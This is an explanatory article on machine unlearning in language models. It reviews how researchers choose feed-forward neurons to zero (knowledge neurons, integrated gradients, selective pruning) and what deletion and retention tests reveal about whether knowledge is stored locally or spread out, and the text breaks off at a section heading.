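# Removing knowledge from neural networks by zeroing neurons: how the neurons are chosen and what the choice shows about storage

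## Neurons, zeroing and the two ablation tests

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something from a trained neural network, such as one person's data, a copyrighted text, an outdated fact, or the ability to write code. The obvious method is to retrain the network without the unwanted material, but for a large language model this costs far too much to repeat for every request. A cheaper method is to find the parts of the network that carry the material and switch them off. Researchers often do this with neurons, small units that each produce a single number, by setting them to zero.

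The same experiment also tests where a model stores knowledge. If zeroing thirty neurons out of several hundred thousand makes the model lose one fact and almost nothing else, that is evidence that the fact depended on those thirty. If the fact survives, either the researchers chose the wrong neurons or no small set of neurons holds it, and it can be hard to tell which. Researchers also disagree about how to choose the neurons. Some methods score each neuron separately, while others score a set of neurons together, across several layers, because neurons may matter only in combination.

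### The feed-forward layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each with two main parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. The feed-forward layer then processes each token's vector separately and adds its result back to that vector. After the last block, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

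Leaving out some constants, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the feed-forward layer as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)\,V$$

Here x is the token's vector, K and V are two matrices of learned weights with the same number of rows, and f is a simple function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The structure is easier to see row by row:

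$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

Each term in this sum is one neuron. Its row of K, the vector k_i, determines which inputs turn it on. Its activation m_i is a number for how strongly it is on, and its row of V, the vector v_i, is what it adds to the output. The model that Geva and colleagues studied has 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each, or 65,536 in total. Current models have more. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons in models of roughly two to four billion parameters.

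Many newer models use a slightly different layer, with a gate. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) gives a neuron's activation in this layer as the product of two terms, (x · g_i) × Swish(x · k_i), where the vector g_i is a third set of learned weights and Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The output is still a sum of value vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, so zeroing a neuron means the same thing in both designs.

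### Why researchers look for facts there

One reason to look for knowledge in feed-forward layers is that they contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. A better reason is Geva and colleagues' proposal that each neuron works like an entry in a lookup table, where the key k_i matches some pattern in the text so far and the value v_i promotes the tokens that tend to follow it.

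To test the keys, they drew 160 neurons at random, ten from each layer, and retrieved the 25 passages of training text that activated each neuron most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the passages mostly shared surface features, often the same last word, while in the upper layers they more often shared a topic, such as television shows. To test the values, the researchers turned each v_i into a ranking of the whole vocabulary and checked whether the top-ranked token matched the one that came next in the passage that activated the neuron most. In the first ten layers it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate climbed to 3.5%, which is still low but far above the 0.0004% expected from a random guess. Some neurons do much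 better. One in layer 15 promotes the word "part", which comes next in 92% of the 50 passages that activate it most.

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) hypothesized that feed-forward neurons hold facts, such as Dublin being the capital of Ireland, as well as patterns of this kind. They chose candidate neurons using integrated gradients, a measure of how much a neuron's activation contributes to the right answer, and then set those activations to zero.

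The lookup-table reading leaves open how many entries one fact takes up. The data behind it gave some reason for caution about matching each fact to a single entry, because a layer's output is usually a blend of hundreds of entries. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the token that ranked first for the layer did not rank first for any single neuron in it.

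Work by Ye and colleagues bears on whether this reading carries over to newer models. They compared neurons with the features of sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's activity into interpretable pieces. People who inspected both found recognisable concepts with almost equal ease. On an automatic test of how well each predicts properties of a text, the neurons of one layer of Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.876 and the autoencoder features 0.879. But a network with random weights scored 0.837 on the same test, so the human inspection is better evidence.

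### Setting a neuron to zero

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, remove whole skills from models, and they spell out which weights have to go. With the constants put back, they write the layer as

$$f(z) = W_{OUT}\,\sigma(W_{IN}\,z + B_{IN}) + B_{OUT}$$

W_IN serves as K and W_OUT as V, σ is the nonlinear function, and the two B terms are constants called biases. To delete a neuron, the researchers set its incoming weights in W_IN, its entry in B_IN and its outgoing weights in W_OUT to zero. B_OUT belongs to the whole layer, so they leave it unchanged. If they cleared only the incoming weights, the bias could still activate the neuron. Once all three are zero, the neuron's term drops out of the sum. The other neurons in the layer behave as before, but later layers receive a different vector, and their neurons may respond differently, sometimes in ways that compensate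 for the loss.

Setting the activation to zero while the model runs has the same effect on the output as clearing the weights. But clearing the weights affects every token from then on, while a researcher can zero an activation at just one position. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, for example, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) intervene only at the last token of a prompt, where the model predicts the next one.

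Ablation means disabling part of a network to see what happens. Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, while mean ablation replaces it with the neuron's mean activation over a dataset. Pochinkov and Schoots observe that the activations of feed-forward neurons cluster tightly around zero, and they treat zero as the default state in which a neuron contributes no information. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, see no special meaning in zero and consider mean ablation slightly more principled.

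Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6, with a mean of 5. Throughout training, the later layers have received about five times its value vector and have adjusted to this as they would to a constant. Setting the activation to 5 removes only the variation, which carries information about the input, while setting it to 0 also removes the constant and gives the later layers a vector unlike any they received in training. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) separates the constant from the variation in the same way for attention heads.

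Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean can also give it a value it never takes. A neuron that is at 0 half the time and at 10 the other half, for example, has a mean of 5. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy and colleagues cite the argument that both zeros and means push a model too far from any state it could really be in. This makes every result in this field harder to interpret, because the damage has two possible causes. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama separate them in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*. The model loses the information the neuron carried, and the unnatural value introduces noise that disrupts the model. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), therefore use whichever constant harms the model least. They conclude that zero and mean ablation mostly measure the disruption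 and are poor estimates of the lost information.

If they are right in general, a fall in accuracy after zeroing could reflect a disturbed network rather than a missing fact. The direct comparisons on feed-forward neurons are more reassuring. Li and Subramani selected neurons for six tasks in five models and ablated them with both zeros and means. They measured how much more accuracy fell than when the same number of random neurons were ablated, as a share of the original accuracy. The two versions of this measure correlated at 0.94 or higher across models and tasks, and for Gemma 2B the averages were 0.57 with zeros and 0.56 with means.

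The absolute size of an effect is less stable. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the language neurons of a 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy on language tasks by 19.6 points when the researchers substituted activations from a contrasting input, and by 6.2 points when they substituted mean activations. Accuracy on other tasks fell by less than a point with either method. It seems reasonable to trust zeroing to identify which neurons matter most, but to trust it less to measure how much they matter.

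### Deletion tests and retention tests

An unlearning experiment needs a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples on which its performance should stay the same. In one experiment, Pochinkov and Schoots use computer code as the forget set and general text as the retain set. In another, they use Python as the forget set and other code as the retain set. Without a retain set, an experiment could succeed by zeroing every neuron in the model. A comparison with randomly chosen neurons is useful for a similar reason, because removing enough neurons harms a network whatever their function.

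Given a ranking of the neurons, researchers can run two tests:

- In a **deletion test**, they zero the k top-ranked neurons, keep all the others, and measure the loss. A large loss means that the chosen neurons are necessary.
- In a **retention test**, they keep the k top-ranked neurons, zero all the others, and measure what performance survives. If most of it survives, the chosen neurons are sufficient.

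With k at 1,000 in a model of 229,376 neurons, a deletion test disables 0.4% of the neurons and a retention test disables 99.6%. The chosen neurons may fail a retention test simply because so few neurons remain active. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) raises this objection for attention heads, arguing that disabling about 1,560 of them removes the general base on which the rest depend. Shilov and colleagues run a milder retention test, zeroing the remaining neurons only in the layers that contain the chosen ones and sparing a few neurons that are important on a large share of all prompts.

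Heimersheim and Nanda stress that necessity and sufficiency are independent of each other. A very small network shows that a neuron can be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose two neurons, a and b, each have activation 1, and the output is max(a, b), which is 1. Zeroing a gives max(0, 1), which is still 1, and zeroing b also leaves the output at 1, so neither neuron appears to matter in a deletion test. Keeping only a gives max(1, 0), which is again 1, and keeping only b gives the same result, so each neuron is sufficient.

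If the output is instead a × b, the intact output is still 1, but zeroing either neuron gives 0, and so does keeping only one. Each neuron is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the first case to an OR gate and the second to an AND gate, and note that transformers can contain both. Parallel components that can substitute for each other behave like OR, and a component that needs the output of an earlier one behaves like AND.

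Deletion and retention give contradictory rankings when a network contains both neurons that can substitute for each other and neurons that work only together. Suppose the output is max(a, b) + c × d and all four activations are 1, so the intact output is 2. Zeroing a or b leaves the output at 2, while zeroing c or d lowers it to 1, so c and d are the important neurons by deletion. Keeping only a or only b gives 1, while keeping only c or only d gives 0, so a and b are the important neurons by retention. Deleting neurons one at a time also misses the joint effect of a and b, since zeroing both lowers the output to 1 but zeroing either alone changes nothing. This is the basic argument for scoring neurons in groups.

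(Mean ablation can give yet another answer. If a and b have activation 1 on every input, their means are also 1, and substituting the mean changes nothing in any of these networks.)

Real models contain neurons that behave much like both toy examples. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". They measured damage as KL divergence, the gap between the model's original and altered predictions, which is zero when the two match. They zeroed the other neurons in those six layers, except for the few they always spare. The gap was then 0.06 with all six neurons present and 4.56 with none. Keeping only one of the six, a neuron in layer 14, reduced the gap to 0.68, so that neuron alone recovers most of the effect. But removing it while keeping the other five left the gap at no more than 0.07, so a test that only deleted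 that neuron would have missed its role. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron from layer 23 raised the gap from 0.05 to 7.37.

The mismatch also appears with units other than neurons. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies edges, the connections between a model's components. In four models, ablating the 20 top-ranked edges destroyed nearly all of the behaviour under study, although the sets of edges sufficient to reproduce it were often large. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a model retained about 70% of its accuracy when the researchers kept only one selected set of attention heads, but it lost less than 6% when they zeroed that set.

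### What localised and distributed storage predict

If storage is localised, a small number of neurons holds a piece of knowledge. Zeroing those neurons should remove it with little harm to the retain set, and keeping only them should preserve it. A retention curve, which plots surviving performance against k, should rise steeply and then level off. If storage is distributed, zeroing a few neurons should do little, and the curve should climb slowly over a wide range of k. The toy networks also show two mixed outcomes, for which a single test would be misleading.

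| | Keeping a few neurons preserves the knowledge | Keeping a few neurons does not preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| **Zeroing a few neurons removes it** | Localised, in one place | Many neurons, some or all of them indispensable (as in a × b) |
| **Zeroing a few neurons does not remove it** | Localised, in several copies (as in max(a, b)) | Distributed over many small contributions |

A poor ranking of neurons can also produce the result in the bottom right cell. If a scoring method picks the wrong neurons, zeroing them has no effect and keeping only them preserves none of the knowledge, even if that knowledge is concentrated in a few other neurons. The strength of the evidence for distributed storage therefore depends on how well the method chose the neurons.

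"Distributed" can also mean either spread or overlap. Spread means that one piece of knowledge relies on many neurons. Overlap means that one neuron serves many pieces of knowledge, so zeroing it to remove one fact also worsens performance on the retain set.

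## Knowledge neurons: one score per neuron for one fact

In 2021, Dai and colleagues made the best-known attempt to trace single facts to single neurons. They used BERT-base, a small model that Google released in 2018, with 12 layers of 3,072 feed-forward neurons each, or 36,864 in total. BERT fills in a blank using the text on both sides, whereas current language models predict the next word. The researchers gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Azerbaijan is ___" and recorded the probability of the correct answer, "Baku". They then scored each neuron by how much it contributed to that probability.

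### Integrated gradients

Scoring a neuron by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly, can give zero to a neuron that matters a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, although reducing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

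Their solution, integrated gradients, is to add up the gradient along the whole way from a baseline x′ (usually zero) to the actual value x. For a function F with several inputs, the score of input i is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The integral is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output.

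This is an instance of a general property called completeness, which means that the scores of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total change in the output. In the toy network with output a × b, where both activations are 1, the gradient with respect to a equals the current value of b, which averages 1/2 as a and b rise together from 0. Each neuron therefore scores 1/2, and the two scores add up to 1, the total change in the output.

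Sundararajan and colleagues also showed that, among methods that add up gradients along a path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to inputs that play identical roles. Later work has found other sets of axioms that single out the same formula. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each of these proofs fixes the type of method and the path in advance, so the score still depends on assumptions.

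Sundararajan and colleagues were scoring inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Dai and colleagues applied the formula to neurons inside the network. If the i-th neuron in layer l normally has activation w̄, its score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i^{(l)}) = \bar{w}_i^{(l)}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha\,\bar{w}_i^{(l)})}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}\,d\alpha$$

where P_x is the probability of the correct answer to prompt x when the researchers hold the neuron at the given activation. A computer cannot evaluate this integral exactly, so they approximated it with a sum over m = 20 steps:

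$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i^{(l)}) \approx \frac{\bar{w}_i^{(l)}}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P_x\!\left(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar{w}_i^{(l)}\right)}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}$$

The method sets the neuron to 5% of its normal activation and computes the gradient, then does the same at 10%, 15% and so on up to 100%. The score is the average of the 20 gradients multiplied by the normal activation. All these passes take time, which *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* cites as an obstacle to scoring the millions of neurons in large models.

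As written, the formula varies one neuron and lets the rest of the network respond as it normally would. Sundararajan and colleagues note that when only one variable changes, completeness means that its score equals the change in the output. Apart from approximation error, a neuron's score is therefore the probability the correct answer would lose if someone zeroed that neuron alone, so zeroing each neuron separately would give the same scores without gradients.

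Such a score therefore misses the same neurons as a single-neuron deletion test, and gives both neurons in the toy network max(a, b) a score of 0. In a × b, each neuron scores 1, so the scores add up to twice the actual output. The scores add up to the output only if the neurons rise together, as they do in some later methods that score neurons jointly.

### From 36,864 scores to about five neurons

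A neuron can score highly because of the sentence rather than the fact. It might respond to the phrase "the capital of" or raise the probability of any proper noun. To filter out such neurons, Dai and colleagues compared different wordings of the same fact. They used the PARAREL dataset, where experts had written several templates for each relation, such as "X is produced by Y" and "X is a product of Y". They kept the 34 relations with at least four templates and drew 50 facts at random for each relation.

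For each wording, they kept the neurons that scored more than 0.3 times the highest score. They called the neurons kept for more than half of the wordings the fact's knowledge neurons.

Very few neurons passed both thresholds. The average was 5.99 per fact in an early version of the paper and 4.13 in the version published in 2022. Most were in the top layers. The researchers list four neurons for Azerbaijan and Baku, one in layer 8, two in layer 9 and one in layer 10. They list three for the birth of the composer Kurt Schwertsik in Vienna, in layers 8 and 10.

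One of these, neuron 1122 in layer 10, is on both lists, although the two facts share no person, place or relation. The filter could not have removed it, because comparing wordings of one fact removes neurons that depend on the wording but keeps any that help with every sentence, whatever the fact.

### What zeroing the neurons did

When Dai and colleagues zeroed a fact's knowledge neurons, the probability of the correct answer fell by 37% on average in the early version of the paper and by 29% in the published one. Doubling the neurons' activations raised it by 46% in the early version and 31% in the published one. In the early version, zeroing lowered the probability of the correct answer for an unrelated fact by only 0.39%, and doubling lowered it by only 0.15%. These are relative changes, so a fall of 37% would take a probability of 0.50 to about 0.32.

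The open-source repository *knowledge neurons* contains an independent replication on a version of BERT that ignores capital letters. The results were similar, except that zeroing the neurons did slightly more damage to unrelated facts. The developer suspects that some of the supposedly unrelated prompts expressed the same fact.

The neurons also responded to sentences that were not used to choose them. Dai and colleagues collected sentences from the web for each fact. The average activation of the fact's neurons was 0.451 on sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Azerbaijan and Baku, 0.020 on sentences that mentioned only the subject, and −0.018 on random sentences.

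In a more ambitious experiment, they tried to make the model unlearn four relations that often involve personal information. For each relation, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons of its facts and replaced their value vectors with zeros. They measured the effect with perplexity, which rises as the model gives lower probabilities to the correct words.

| Erased relation | Perplexity on it, before → after | Change | Perplexity on other relations, before → after | Change |
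|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | +106.6% | 120.3 → 121.6 | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | +36.7% | 143.6 → 149.5 | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | +128.2% | 120.1 → 125.3 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 → 140 | +141.2% | 138.0 → 151.9 | +10.1% |

The effect is impressively selective for 20 neurons out of 36,864, but it is far from erasure. If the researchers measured perplexity on the missing word alone, a value of 28 means the model gave the correct country a typical probability of 1 in 28 before the operation, compared with about 1 in 38 afterward. For birthplaces the typical probability was only 1 in 1,450 to begin with, so there was little knowledge to erase. The side effects varied and were largest for work location, the relation with the largest proportional effect.

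Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, was sceptical in a 2021 forum discussion of the first version of Dai and colleagues' paper. He accepted that a few neurons had an unusually large effect on particular facts, but pointed out that the correct answers kept much of their probability when those neurons were zeroed, so the model must have held some of the knowledge elsewhere. Also, if a model is fragile, disrupting its recall of a fact does not show where the fact is stored. He doubted that it mattered which attribution method was used, and suggested that searching directly for neurons whose removal does damage would probably work even better. The two methods should rank neurons in nearly the same order, given what the attribution formula computes for a single neuron.

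Dai and colleagues' experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since the model is tiny by current standards and each answer was a single word. But their method is still in use, so it still matters whether the neurons it finds store facts. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026), for instance, uses the method to find neurons related to knowledge about social bias and then strengthens them.

### The same method finds grammar

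If the method locates facts, it might give different results for something other than a fact. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied it to grammar. They used pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses", and scored BERT's neurons by their contribution to the correct determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those").

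One neuron in layer 9 was selected for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and never for singular combinations. Another, in layer 10, was selected for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of the combinations with "that", and never for plural ones. When the researchers zeroed the layer 9 neuron, plural words became less probable and most singular words became more probable. The effect extended to words they had not used in the search, such as "both" and "several".

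Niu and colleagues found that grammar was just as localised as facts by the measures Dai and colleagues had used. They adjusted the share of sentences in which a neuron had to recur until between two and five neurons remained. The required share averaged between 62% and 78% for six tests of grammatical agreement, and between 52% and 81% for six factual relations. The neurons for both grammar and facts were in the top layers.

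The plural neuron did not follow the rules of grammar exactly. Zeroing it also made "scattered" less likely, a word that occurs more often with plural nouns but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", meaning the tendencies of certain words to appear together, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge.

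Their other argument is that the effect is often too small to change the model's answer. Editing the selected neurons clearly changed probabilities, but on the grammatical tests it reversed the model's choice between the correct and incorrect word in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite an evaluation in which edits based on Dai and colleagues' method succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

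The grammar result undermines the inference from a short list of neurons to a stored fact, because the method also produces a short list for a general rule of the language. The neurons found for facts may still be relevant to those facts. A model has to learn both that "these" takes a plural and that Baku is the capital of Azerbaijan, and it could store both in the same way. Whether an association between words counts as "knowledge" is partly a question of definition. The weak effect on the model's choices is a more serious problem for unlearning, because a model that still gives the same answer has not lost the fact in any sense that matters to a person whose data it contains.

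### Neurons for a fact or for a sentence

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested whether the neurons belong to a fact, in which case two wordings of the same question should lead to the same neurons. They located neurons separately for each wording in GPT-2 and two larger models, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b, using three methods, one of them Dai and colleagues'. They scored each fact's consistency by dividing the number of neurons found for more than one wording by the number found for at least one.

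The scores were low even though the measure is lenient, counting a neuron as consistent if it turns up for just two wordings out of many. The researchers set a threshold and called the facts below it inconsistent. All three methods agreed in placing 42% of facts in this group for GPT-2, 55% for LLaMA2-7b and 77% for LLaMA3-8b. These percentages depend on the threshold, but with Dai and colleagues' method on LLaMA3-8b, even the consistent facts averaged only 0.16, compared with 0.03 for the inconsistent ones.

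They then set the weights of the selected neurons to zero and measured the results on scales where higher is better. Reliability is success on the original wording, generalisation is success on other wordings, and locality is how well the answers to unrelated questions survive. These are the results for inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b:

| Neurons zeroed | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality | Increase in perplexity |
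|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those found for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those found for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those with high, steady scores across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Zeroing the neurons found for one wording of a fact barely affected the model's recall of it under other wordings. A user could therefore recover the fact by rephrasing the question, which would be a serious failure in unlearning. Zeroing every neuron found for any wording worked better on rephrasings, but it doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text and damaged many unrelated answers.

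Chen and colleagues conclude that, for most facts, the neurons correspond to the query. They also propose that attention selects which neurons supply the answer to a particular question. When they weakened the strongest attention scores for a query, the activations of that query's neurons fell, while those of neurons linked to other wordings hardly changed.

The last row of the table complicates this conclusion. There, the researchers gave each neuron a score that rises with its average across wordings and falls with its variation between them. Zeroing the neurons chosen this way achieved three quarters of the generalisation of the much more destructive approach, with a small fraction of the damage. So some neurons do seem to serve a fact under several wordings, even among the inconsistent facts, and part of the earlier failure came from choosing neurons from a single sentence. Dai and colleagues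 had designed their filter to avoid this, but it would not have helped much here, since few neurons in the larger models recur often enough to pass it. Even the best selection left rephrasings largely unaffected, with a generalisation of 0.30.

### Influence and storage

Neurons can also recur too often, as neuron 1122 did in BERT. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, examined this in the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Balogh had already identified 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons that seem to regulate its general behaviour. Some activate when the next word is hard to predict and push the model towards common function words such as "the", "in" and "and". Others respond to broad features of the text, such as whether a clause is continuing.

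Balogh then scored the layer's neurons with Dai and colleagues' method on 20 factual prompts and took the top 20 neurons for each prompt. On average, 7.3 of the 20 belonged to the group of 27, whereas a random choice would have included about 0.18. Eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts. If the top neurons stored individual facts, they should have differed between prompts with answers as unrelated as "Berlin", "Jupiter" and "Au", the symbol for gold.

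Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points, though it should have fallen if those neurons stored the fact. The probability rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, by between 0.3 and 24.3 points, barely changed for two and fell by 2.1 points for one. Ablating attention heads lowered it by 1.4 points. According to Balogh, attention had already brought the answer to the last layer, where the top-ranked neurons lowered its probability by promoting function words.

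Balogh says the mistake is to confuse influence with storage. A neuron has influence if changing it changes the answer. It stores a fact only if its weights contain the information that distinguishes that fact from others. Balogh compares the neurons to road signs, which affect where drivers end up without containing the destinations.

Suppose a toy model's support for "Baku" is g × m, where m is a neuron that encodes the link between Azerbaijan and Baku, and g is a neuron that is active whenever the model answers a question. As with a × b, zeroing either neuron reduces the support to 0, and integrated gradients give both the same score. No deletion test on this fact can therefore distinguish them. A researcher has to look at other facts, where the model's support for the answer will also depend on g but not on m.

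Another test is to copy activations from one prompt to another and see whether the fact transfers too. Balogh copied the activations of the top 20 neurons for five pairs of countries, and the capital did not transfer in any of them. Balogh acknowledges that five cases are weak evidence.

The increase of 8.0 points is hard to interpret because, by the formula, zeroing a single neuron with a positive score should lower the probability of the correct answer. Zeroing twenty such neurons together could still raise it if they interact strongly. Alternatively, the ranking may have used the absolute value of the score, in which case the top 20 would include neurons that lower the answer's probability, and zeroing those would raise it. Balogh describes the neurons as having high causal influence, which fits either explanation. The recurrence of the same neurons across unrelated facts does not depend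 on which explanation is correct, and Balogh also considers it the more robust finding.

The test also covers only 20 prompts and one layer of a different model, which is far too little to settle what Dai and colleagues found. They ranked neurons from all layers together, kept about five per fact and filtered them across different wordings of the fact. Balogh took 20 neurons from one layer for each prompt and describes no such filter. The last layer is an especially doubtful place to look for facts, because a model has almost completed its prediction by then. Balogh does cite evidence that feed-forward layers in the middle of a model promote correct answers, but leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts or only influence them.

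### Evidence for the original claim

In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) found the same fault in the score in a larger model and partly corrected it. The model was Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons. They turned questions into multiple-choice form so that the model could give a long answer as a single letter. They judged a set of neurons by how much changing it affected the relevant question, divided by how much it affected unrelated ones. A ratio of 1 means the neurons are not specific to the question at all.

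On questions from six school subjects, neurons chosen with an adapted version of Dai and colleagues' method had a ratio of exactly 1.0, both when the researchers zeroed them and when they doubled them. The researchers then multiplied each neuron's score by a factor that shrinks as the neuron recurs across questions:

$$\log\frac{|C|}{n_i + 1}$$

Here |C| is the number of questions and n_i is the number for which neuron i scored highly. They also excluded any neuron that appeared for more than 30% of the questions. With both corrections, the ratio for zeroing rose from 1.0 to 5.6 on school subjects and from 1.8 to 36.0 on a set of factual questions in six languages.

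The excluded neurons were mostly in the top layers. One promoted "in", "and", "to" and "for", another promoted punctuation, and others promoted the option letters B and C. They closely resemble the function-word neurons that Balogh found in GPT-2. So in both models, the plain score is high for neurons that help produce answers in general. In Llama-2-7B, excluding these neurons left about a dozen per question, with a much more specific effect.

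That is evidence for a limited version of the original claim. A small set of neurons can matter much more for one question than for others, but it does not hold the whole answer. Zeroing the corrected sets changed the model's prediction for only 18.2% of the school questions and 24.8% of the language questions. The neurons selected for any two school subjects also overlapped by 35% to 49%, so zeroing those for biology would probably affect chemistry too.

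Dai and colleagues obtained their most specific result by rewriting neurons. They took the knowledge neurons of a fact, left out those shared by 10% or more of the facts with the same relation, and changed the value vectors of the rest. They subtracted the old answer's representation from each vector and added eight times the new answer's. This changed the model's answer in 48.5% of cases and produced the intended new answer in 34.4%. The same operation on random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one. Christiano had objected to the first version of the paper that adding the new answer's vector to any active neuron should push the model towards that answer. The comparison shows that the choice of neurons matters, but random neurons are a weak control because many of them would hardly be active on the sentence.

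More recent evidence for localisation concerns people and places rather than facts about them. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports single neurons in early layers that respond to one particular entity, such as Barack Obama. In Qwen2.5-7B, multiplying such a neuron's activation by a negative number made the model much worse at recalling facts about that entity. The model still wrote fluently and answered questions about other entities. The neurons also responded to aliases, acronyms, misspellings and other languages, so they did not depend on one wording, as the neurons studied by Chen, Cao and colleagues did.

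The effect was weaker and less consistent in the other six models tested. Reversing an activation is also a stronger intervention than zeroing it, because it both removes the neuron's contribution and pushes later layers in the opposite direction. And the model could need a neuron that identifies Obama to retrieve many facts stored elsewhere. Disabling that neuron would then block access to those facts without erasing them.

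## Pruning by comparing activity on two datasets

Measuring how much each neuron contributes to one answer is slow, and it suits a single fact better than a skill such as programming, which has no single right answer. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) instead ran a model on computer code and on general text, recorded how active each neuron was on both, and zeroed the neurons that were much more active on code. Their method, selective pruning, takes less computation and needs no gradients. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) groups it with methods that work directly from activations and so avoid backpropagation, the backward pass through the network used to compute gradients.

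Pochinkov and Schoots treat zero as a neuron's default state, so they assume that a neuron matters most for the text on which its activation is furthest from zero.

### Four measures of activity

Let z(d) be a neuron's activation on token d of a dataset D, let #D be the number of tokens, and let z̄ be the neuron's mean activation. Pochinkov and Schoots define four measures of the neuron's importance to the dataset:

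$$I_{\text{freq}} = \frac{\#\{d : z(d) > 0\}}{\#D} \qquad\qquad I_{\text{abs}} = \frac{1}{\#D}\sum_{d}|z(d)|$$

$$I_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\#D}\sum_{d} z(d)^2} \qquad\qquad I_{\text{std}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\#D}\sum_{d}\left(z(d)-\bar z\right)^2}$$

The first measure is the share of tokens on which the activation is positive, and the second is the activation's average size. The third also measures size but gives more weight to rare, large activations. The fourth is the standard deviation, which is included because a neuron that always has the same value gives later layers no information about the input. A neuron with an activation of 5 on every token would score 1, 5, 5 and 0 on the four measures.

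Whichever measure they use, a neuron's score is its importance to the forget set divided by its importance to the retain set:

$$\mathrm{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},\,n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},\,n)+\epsilon}$$

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Suppose one neuron has an average absolute activation of 0.8 on code and 0.1 on other text. Ignoring ε, its score is 8. Another neuron averages 2.0 on code and 1.6 on other text, so its score is 1.25. The method zeroes the first neuron before the second, even though the second is 2.5 times as active on code, because removing the second would probably also harm the model's performance on other text.

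The score doesn't measure how strongly a neuron affects the output, which also depends on its value vector. A neuron with a value vector near zero adds almost nothing to the layer's output, however active it is, but could still score 8. A neuron that averages 0.0008 on code and 0.0001 on other text could also score 8, unless ε is large enough to prevent it. This is a serious weakness in principle, and *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports that rankings based on activation are far worse than attribution at identifying neurons a model doesn't need.

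Selective pruning can find duplicate neurons that a single-neuron deletion test would miss. In the toy network max(a, b), integrated gradients give both neurons a score of 0, but selective pruning gives both a high score and removes them together if they are active on the forget set and quiet on the retain set. However, it will also select neurons that are active but have no effect.

### Removing the ability to write code

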